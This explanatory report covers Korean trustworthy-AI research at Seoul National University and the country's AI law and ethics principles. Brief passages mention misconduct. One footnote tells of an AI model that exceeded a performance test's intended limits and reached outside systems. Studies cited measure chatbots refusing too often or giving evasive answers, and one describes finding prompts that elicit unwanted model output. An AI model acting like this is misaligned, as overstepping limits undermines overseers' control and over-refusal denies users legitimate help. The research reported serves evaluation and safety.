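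In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026), including Cheon, used CKKS encryption to run Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and later Llama-3-8B. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Llama-3-8B system to compare it with their own software. They put its reported time at 116 seconds on one graphics card and 20 seconds on eight. Their own version took 85.3 seconds on one card and 21.6 on eight for a prompt with 128 private tokens, or roughly a hundred English words. The relative error compared with the unencrypted result was about 0.035%.

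These times cover only processing the prompt, and each word of the answer would need further encrypted computation. Without encryption, one such card normally processes a prompt of this length in well under a second. Encrypted chat is therefore possible but slow and expensive, and the method is better suited to smaller tasks such as scoring a single record.

Companies have begun to adopt homomorphic encryption. LG Uplus, a Korean telecoms company, plans to use CryptoLab's version in its AI services, according to 박 (2026), in *LGU+, AI 서비스에 동형암호 적용한다…“복호화 없어 해킹에도 안전”*. Cheon is CryptoLab's chief executive as well as an SNU professor. He argued in an interview with 박 (2026), in *AI로 해킹 막아도 DB 뚫리면 끝…데이터 보안 강화해야*, that AI used for defence cannot always beat AI used for attack, so companies should protect the data itself. The argument is sensible, but his company sells the product it favours.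 Homomorphic encryption protects data only as long as attackers don't get the key, and it doesn't stop a model from revealing personal data it memorised in training.

A 2024 paper on the Center for Trustworthy AI's list is about federated learning, which keeps raw data with its owners. This does not by itself guarantee privacy, because the model updates the owners share can reveal something about their data.

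### CTAI's second phase

After a first phase on general criteria and metrics, the Center for Trustworthy AI plans a system to check generative models for bias, harmfulness, identifiability, safety and security. It also plans software modules that companies can use. The plan does not define identifiability, which could mean either that people can recognise AI-made content or that someone could identify a person from a model's output.

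A loan model gives one of a few answers, which developers can count by group. Because a chatbot can write almost anything, its testers must first decide which questions to ask and who judges the replies.

CTAI's researchers had already started on several parts of this plan. Their papers present methods for finding prompts that make a language model produce unwanted output and for training the smaller "guard" models that screen out harmful text. CTAI's *Group 1 (Fairness / Safety)* offers code for a 2025 method of reducing bias in image generators.

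All five items are properties of models and leave out users' trust, although whether people believe a chatbot when it is wrong matters just as much. CTAI lists an April 2025 seminar under *Conferences* on "calibrating" trust in conversational AI, which means matching people's trust to how reliable a system is. CTAI's director, Eun-Ju Lee, has also co-written three studies of how language models answer questions about opinions and values.

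### SQuARe

*SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of the three, was a project with NAVER, whose cloud subsidiary paid for the work. SAPI's director, Yong Lim, and the law professor Sangchul Park also co-wrote the paper.

SQuARe is about ordinary users who ask sensitive questions, whereas most safety research at the time dealt with users who were trying to provoke a model. Some of the questions are divisive, such as whether school meals should be free. Some have a clear ethical answer, such as whether to give up a seat to an elderly passenger. Others ask for a prediction, such as whether to invest in Samsung. The team called an answer acceptable if it was "harmless, but non-evasive".

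They built the dataset in several steps:

1. They collected 18,566 Korean headlines and petition titles on sensitive issues.
2. HyperCLOVA, NAVER's language model, wrote keywords for each title and then questions based on them.
3. A filter removed purely factual questions, and crowd workers judged which of the rest were sensitive.
4. HyperCLOVA wrote acceptable and unacceptable answers to each question.
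5. A classifier picked out the answers it found hardest to judge, and three workers labelled each of these.

The team ran the process three times and retrained the filter and the classifier on the new labels each time. In all, 258 workers took part. The final dataset has about 49,000 sensitive questions, 42,000 acceptable answers and 46,000 unacceptable ones.

In one test, the researchers had each model write eight answers to a question and used a classifier trained on SQuARe to choose the most acceptable. Human judges then compared the chosen answers with unfiltered ones. The share of unacceptable answers fell from 45.1% to 20.8% for HyperCLOVA and from 22.4% to 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3. These results are for older models, a 2021 version of HyperCLOVA and a 2022 version of GPT-3. The method left the models themselves unchanged and required them to generate eight times as much text.

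The labels are less certain than the dataset's size suggests. The workers' agreement on whether an answer was acceptable was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is partly because the researchers chose hard cases, but people also disagree about what a chatbot should say. One of the model answers calls free school meals an important issue that needs further discussion, which is harmless, but many users would find it evasive.

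### Value Portrait

SQuARe sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead measures which values a model favours. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values (including benevolence, security, tradition and power) and the "Big Five" personality traits.

Earlier datasets relied on annotators to say which value a text expressed. The SNU team asked people how closely sample texts matched their own thinking, then compared the answers with those people's values. Only 5% of the items from one such dataset and 10% from another fitted their labels. An annotator may think a sentence sounds traditional even though people who value tradition are no more likely than others to agree with it.

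The team therefore chose 104 real queries from conversations with chatbots, a Reddit forum and the advice column Dear Abby. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each, which gave 520 items. The researchers had first asked it to write replies that expressed particular values, but only about 11% did.

Next, 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply. They also filled in standard questionnaires about their values and personality. If people who valued tradition tended to identify with a reply, for example, the researchers linked that reply to tradition. A link required a correlation above 0.3 in either direction and statistical significance at the 5% level, and 836 of the 7,800 possible links met both criteria.

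With 46 raters, a correlation that strong arises by chance about 4% of the time. If no real links existed, more than 300 of the 7,800 would still pass, so some of the 836 are probably accidental. The same group later computed the links from four fifths of the raters and found that they helped predict which replies the remaining fifth would identify with, which supports the method as a whole.

The researchers tested 44 models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, by asking each to rate the replies as the people did, using six versions of the prompt. A model's score for a value is its average rating of the replies linked to that value, minus its average rating of all replies. Most models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction, and gave less weight to power, achievement and tradition. Reasoning models scored higher on benevolence, and larger models had stronger preferences.

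The researchers also told GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, or as someone on the political left or right. They compared the results with data on 37,498 people in the European Social Survey.

| Difference in score | GPT-4o | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition, men minus women | +0.58 | −0.11 |
| Self-direction, men minus women | −0.37 | +0.03 |
| Hedonism, left minus right | +0.74 | +0.03 |
| Stimulation, left minus right | +0.39 | +0.07 |

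The groups GPT-4o simulated differed from each other much more than the real groups did. The sizes of these differences are not strictly comparable, because people answered a standard questionnaire while GPT-4o rated the replies in Value Portrait. But a difference in scale would not explain why GPT-4o portrayed men as more traditional than women, when women scored slightly higher on tradition in the survey.

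Instructions to adopt a value also had uneven effects. When the researchers told GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08.

All the raters answered in English and the survey is European, so the benchmark can't measure whether a model's values suit Korean users. This is a gap for CTAI, which wants an assessment framework that fits Korean society and law.

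### Whether ratings predict behaviour

Value Portrait's items are realistic, but the model only rates them. A bank planning a customer chatbot needs to know what the chatbot will write. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that language models' traits, as measured by questionnaires, are stable but do not consistently predict the models' behavior in other tasks.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) takes up this objection and is the strongest recent SNU work on testing language models. Eun-Ju Lee and others from the Value Portrait team also worked on it. The researchers gave eight open models four standard questionnaires on values and personality. They then calculated how likely each model was to write each of Value Portrait's replies, without asking it to rate anything. A value ranked high if the model gave high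 probability to the replies linked to it.

Two questionnaires about values ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlation with the model's reply probabilities was only about 0.3. For personality, the questionnaires had a correlation of 0.77 with each other and between 0.11 and 0.26 with the reply probabilities. Results varied widely between models, and the correlation between a values questionnaire and the reply probabilities was 0.72 for one model and −0.08 for another.

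Song and colleagues think models recognise what a questionnaire is measuring. An item about having "a forgiving nature" obviously concerns agreeableness, and a model trained to be pleasant will endorse it. The models could usually name the trait behind a questionnaire item but almost never the one behind a Value Portrait reply. The researchers then rewrote the questionnaires to hide the traits, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation in the answers that the traits explained fell from 49% to 24% on the personality test and from 53% to 43% on the values test, though the second drop could be due to chance.

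A similar split appeared with imagined personas. Telling a model to answer as an older or a right-wing person shifted its questionnaire answers in roughly the direction that real people's answers differ. Its reply probabilities also shifted, but on average the shifts had no consistent relation to the human pattern. A company that uses personas to simulate customers could therefore get believable survey answers and still learn little about what such customers would say.

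The reply probabilities have a weakness too. Replies linked to the same value were no more alike in probability than replies grouped at random. The models may have no stable values, as the researchers suspect, but wording may also affect the probability of a reply so much that it hides the effect of values. In that case, the measure would be too noisy to correlate strongly with any questionnaire. Length alone does not explain the gap, which remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

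A different method produced similar evidence. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a questionnaire about chatbot habits, such as refusing too often, and had 151 people rate what 25 models wrote. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09, although it reached 0.40 for wordiness. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is less dismissive and describes the match between self-reports and behaviour as selective. It examines whether the match depends on how specific the questions are and whether behaviour is tested in the same session.

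Value Portrait's ratings are better evidence of how models describe themselves than of what they will write. The probability that a model gives a particular reply is closer to its behaviour, but outside testers can calculate it only if the developer discloses the probability of each word, which many commercial services do not do.

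## Privacy policy, the AI Basic Act and the national ethics principles, 2022 to 2026

The law partly determines what a developer must disclose about a model and to whom. Korea's main law on this is the AI Basic Act, which covers many kinds of AI. The government chose this single-law design against the advice of Sangchul Park, an SNU law professor who also co-wrote the fair clustering paper.

### Park's argument against "AI monism"

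*Heterogeneity of AI-Induced Societal Harms and the Failure of Omnibus AI Laws* (Park, 2023) argued that AI mostly causes harms that already existed in the fields where people now use it. For example, a biased hiring program does much the same damage as a biased recruiter, and a self-driving car can hit a pedestrian just as a human driver can. Park used the term "AI monism" for the contrary belief that AI is one kind of thing whose harms have common causes and need uniform remedies. He blamed this belief for laws that hold every high-risk system to the same rules on fairness, transparency, accountability, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. One of his two examples was the EU's AI Act, then still a draft.

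Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, explains why a single set of duties doesn't suit all AI systems. A bank's loan model should come with an account of the criteria it applies to people, while a useful explanation of a system that runs a water plant consists of safety standards, test procedures and incident logs. For human oversight, Park would make banks and employers responsible for having a person make the final decision in lending and hiring, and would make the developer of a power plant's system responsible for having someone watch it and step in during an emergency. Many of these fields also have their own regulators, so a general law can leave companies with two overlapping sets of rules. Park's papers on the legal oversight of AI deal separately with generative models, classification models, and autonomous vehicles and robots.

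Four Korean civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and the Institute for Digital Rights, campaigned instead for an EU-style law that would ban some uses outright. Park reports that they considered this essential to protect fundamental rights without gaps. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, an interview with the institute's director, Jang Yeo-kyung, suggests a good reason. People are often unaware of the risks from AI that works out of sight in hiring, welfare, finance and public administration. Separate laws for each field are little use to someone who doesn't know that AI was used to assess them, whereas a general duty to tell people would cover every field.

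The harms are also harder to separate than Park's argument implies. XPRS, the genetic risk tool that an SNU panel assessed, might be less accurate for patients who are neither Korean nor Japanese, which would be a problem of both safety and fairness. Park's argument is therefore stronger against imposing identical duties on every field than against having a single law, because one law could set a few common duties, such as notice, and leave the rest to each field.

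### Haksoo Ko at the privacy regulator

Korea already had one law that applied in every field, its privacy law, and Haksoo Ko, another SNU lawyer, took charge of enforcing it. Ko was the first principal investigator of CTAI, and the OECD's profile *Haksoo Ko* also lists him as co-director of SAPI and president of the Korean Association for AI and Law. He writes in *Initial Principal Investigator's Message* that soon after CTAI began in 2022, he left its research to chair the PIPC for three years.

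In July 2024 the commission issued a guideline on training AI with personal data that is publicly available online. Developers could rely on their "legitimate interests" instead of asking each person for consent, but only if they had a proper purpose, needed the data and could show that their interest clearly outweighed people's rights. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its chatbot app in Korea on the commission's recommendation. The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies abroad without the users' consent.

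The commission has nine members, so neither action was Ko's alone, and there is no evidence that it used CTAI's research for either. Ko returned to SNU in October 2025 and says he expects his policy experience to inform the center's work. In June 2026 he took part in a forum on consumer trust. The center's *Media* page lists a press report on the forum under the headline "AI Innovation Is Impossible Without Consumer Trust", a position that would fit both the guideline and the DeepSeek case.

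### What the AI Basic Act requires

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. MSIT originally wanted the Act to include the principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civil society groups objected, and in 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle. The Assembly removed it before passing the Act, but most of the provisions still promote the industry.

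The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines this as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, including medical devices, drinking water, hiring and loan assessments.

| Article | What it covers | What the business must do |
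|---|---|---|
| 31 | High-impact and generative AI | Tell users in advance that AI is in use, and label generated content |
| 32 | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | Manage risks, monitor safety accidents and report to MSIT |
| 33 | Any AI product or service | Check whether the AI is high-impact, and ask MSIT if necessary |
| 34 | High-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, assign human oversight and keep records |
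| 35 | High-impact AI | Try to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights beforehand |

The government's decree of 21 January 2026 and the ministry's guidelines set out the detailed rules. Inside a chatbot app, a logo or a line of text is enough to label generated content. Content that users download needs either a visible or audible mark, or a machine-readable mark plus at least one visible or audible notice. Realistic fakes need a mark that people can perceive. Article 32 applies only if a system reaches the computing threshold, uses state-of-the-art technology and could pose a broad and significant risk. No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote.

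Article 12 covers the AI Safety Institute, which MSIT asked to prepare the guideline on Article 32. Article 30 provides for state support for verifying and certifying AI safety and trustworthiness, and CTAI's metrics would be obvious candidates for that work.

The penalties are light. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a business that skips the rights assessment faces no fine. MSIT also announced a one-year grace period for fines and investigations, during which it would investigate only serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses. The period ends in January 2027 unless the ministry extends it. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* points out that the Act bans no uses of AI, unlike the EU's AI Act. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, calls the result "largely an empty shell" and argues that only the privacy law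 is strong enough to regulate AI.

The Assembly has already amended the Act. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), some changes took effect on 22 January 2026 and the government scheduled the rest for 21 July. In the list of articles published under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), all the new articles are in the chapter on promotion and cover matters such as the cost of using AI products and support for research institutes.

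### The bank as user and the applicant as bystander

Suppose a software company sells a loan model to a bank, and the bank uses it to reject an applicant. Under the EU's law, both the company and the bank have duties to protect the applicant. Under MSIT's guidelines, the bank is a "user" whom the company must inform and protect, and the applicant is only an "affected person". In the AI Basic Act, only Article 35 directly concerns affected persons, and it has no penalty.

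Park makes the same point with a hiring program and traces the problem to two causes. The Assembly wrote "users" into the Act where the EU had protected everyone affected. MSIT then interpreted the law to exempt businesses that merely use AI from its duties, because it feared burdening the whole economy. The guidelines recommend that developers consider affected people, but Park finds no basis for this in the statute. He also thinks a court could reject the ministry's interpretation, since "AI use business operator" seems to describe the bank better than the company that sold it the software.

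The ministry has also narrowed the high-impact category. Its guideline covers hiring only when the process is fully automated, and loan reviews only in certain cases. The ministry said few current uses qualify apart from highly automated cars. A bank could therefore ignore the fairness measures that SNU's statisticians have developed without breaking the AI Basic Act. A rejected loan applicant has a better claim under the privacy law, which since March 2024 has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision.

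*A Tough Balancing Act* found that Korea's pursuit of both innovation and safety had produced "confusion and, in some cases, incongruity", and the treatment of the loan applicant is a clear example. Park and the civil society groups both want the law to protect the people whom AI affects. In December 2026, EU and Korean officials also named hiring discrimination as one of the dangers of AI, according to *EU, Korea call for stronger human rights safeguards in AI era* (Kumar, 2026).

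### The 2026 AI Ethics Principles

Article 27 is the basis for a separate, voluntary set of national ethics principles, which replace the 2020 standards. MSIT and a government research institute began work on them in December 2025. The ministry launched an expert advisory group on 13 March 2026 and hoped to finish by June, according to MLex's *South Korea starts drafting AI ethics principles to overhaul 2020 guidelines* (2026). It published a first draft on 28 May and took comments until 8 July, as The Asia Business Daily's *Draft of National AI Ethics Principles Unveiled* reported. The public had about six weeks to comment, compared with eighteen days in 2020. After a public debate on 14 August about a second draft, the government approved the final text on 21 August and announced it three days later.

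| | 2020 standards | May 2026 draft | August 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main values | Human dignity, public good of society, use for a proper purpose | Human dignity, common good of society, technological trustworthiness | Human dignity, common good of society, sustainability of humanity |
| Detailed principles | Human rights, privacy, diversity, preventing harm, publicness, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety, transparency | Human autonomy, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, sustainability, safety, transparency | Human-centeredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability, transparency |

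Accountability was in the 2020 standards but not in the May draft. The ministry made it a separate principle again after receiving 116 written comments, according to *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점* (최, 2026). Sustainability moved up to become a value. Trustworthiness is no longer a value, but reliability is now a principle. The same Korean word can mean either, an ambiguity NAVER's managers had noticed in their own draft.

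The new principles are closer than the old ones to the qualities that SNU's engineers measure. Fairness now appears by name, and reliability is close to robustness. Under the principles, providers should keep checking that a system maintains a minimum level of performance suited to its purpose, and should prepare for misuse and outside attacks, according to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles*. But the ministry has not said what the minimum is or how to measure it.

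The ministry also gave users responsibilities, such as not accepting AI's answers uncritically. A summary on the PyTorch Korea forum describes tables that divide the work among AI suppliers, users, and government and society. It also quotes a footnote about an AI model that exceeded the intended limits of a performance test and gained access to outside systems.

Critics called the principles unenforceable and vague. In *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, said that "there are no sanctions for not following them" and that industries should write more concrete rules of their own. An industry official said that companies already had to do most of what the principles set out. *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개…업계 "권리 보호·기업 지침 보강해야* (김, 2026) reported that civil society groups had asked for protection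 of basic rights and a procedure for people harmed by AI, while companies wanted practical guides.

Choi Woo-seok, the ministry official responsible for AI safety and trust, defended the ministry's approach in August by arguing that voluntary compliance makes further regulation unnecessary, as Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* reported. His colleague Kim Kyung-man said that Korea already had binding rules in the AI Basic Act but also needed a minimum standard that everyone could accept and that could change with the times.

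Choi Woo-seok's argument depends on someone checking whether companies comply. The ministry plans to give companies explanatory guides and checklists, but the companies will fill in the checklists themselves. The principles may still have some force, since Kakao's head of AI safety worried that a clause on disclosing training data would influence future laws.

### How far SNU researchers shaped the rules

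SNU's influence is easiest to trace in the government's AI Action Plan of February 2026. In Item 34 of the plan, the government says the AI Basic Act's regulatory provisions lack "clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency" and directs MSIT to improve them. Park had chaired a subcommittee of the Korean Association for AI and Law that drafted amendments to the Act, and he writes that this draft was the prototype for Item 34. Since 2025 he has also been a member of the Global Cooperation Committee of the presidential council that issued the plan. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Alice Oh, played a large part in writing the item.

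This is Park's own account of his success, but he cites the pages of the draft, so anyone can compare the two texts. One subcommittee wrote the draft, and the association as a whole struggled to agree on a position. Item 34 is only an instruction to the ministry, and changing the duties in the Act would take a vote of the National Assembly.

Park had less success in 2021, when MSIT's leaders consulted experts just after the EU proposed its AI Act. He advised them not to copy it, but they later did so in a milder form. He attributes this largely to the ministry's wish to extend its authority, though he also acknowledges public pressure to legislate quickly.

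CTAI has a smaller documented role in these policies. Park is affiliated with the center, and the National Research Foundation, which funds it, paid for a quarter of his study of the Act under a grant for "Trustworthy AI". But the sources MSIT credits for its guideline on high-impact AI are a Korean standards body's guideline, the US NIST framework and the EU's AI Act. According to Park, MSIT's guideline sets out broad procedures without adapting them to different uses, the same fault CTAI's researchers had found in existing standards. No Korean or international standards body is known to have adopted a CTAI metric.

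The evidence linking SNU to the ethics principles is weaker still. The ministry had an expert advisory group, but neither MLex nor The Asia Business Daily names its members, so their reports don't show whether anyone from SNU was on it. SAPI has had an AI ethics guideline task force since at least August 2025, four months before the ministry began its revision. The task force and the revision could be connected, but no document establishes that they are.

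CTAI also lists its director, Eun-Ju Lee, as a participant in a stakeholder consultation on an AI Safety Ecosystem Master Plan. She could state her views there, but it is unknown whether the planners adopted any of them. Formal positions are better evidence of access, and the clearest examples are Ko's three years at the PIPC and Park's seat on the council's committee.

### Views at the conferences and seminars

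SAPI and CTAI also bring officials, companies and researchers together. They jointly organised the *Seoul AI Policy Conference 2025* (Center for Trustworthy AI, 2025), and the conference returned in June 2026. A press report on its session about competition and industrial policy was headlined "AI Basic Act Should Focus on Promotion, Not Regulation". The headline does not name the speaker, so the view cannot be attributed to SAPI or CTAI. Park, by contrast, wants duties that suit each use and protect the people affected.

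Another session that month gave reasons for more protection. Reports on its discussion of minors described a sharp rise in child sexual exploitation material and a lack of safeguards for children who talk to AI assistants. CTAI's monthly seminars in 2026 dealt less with the Act itself and included sessions on the technical side of AI reliability, the use of AI in court proceedings and the work of a UN advisory body on AI.

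At SAPI's 2026 colloquium, Erin Egan of Meta spoke about how Korea could become one of the top three AI powers. Korean civil society groups have objected to the government's emphasis on promoting AI, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say*. The titles of CTAI's recent events mention none of these groups, but they name few speakers, so some of the groups may have taken part. If none did, the events have the same gap that the AI ELSI Center's members once criticised in the ethics charters of ministries and companies.
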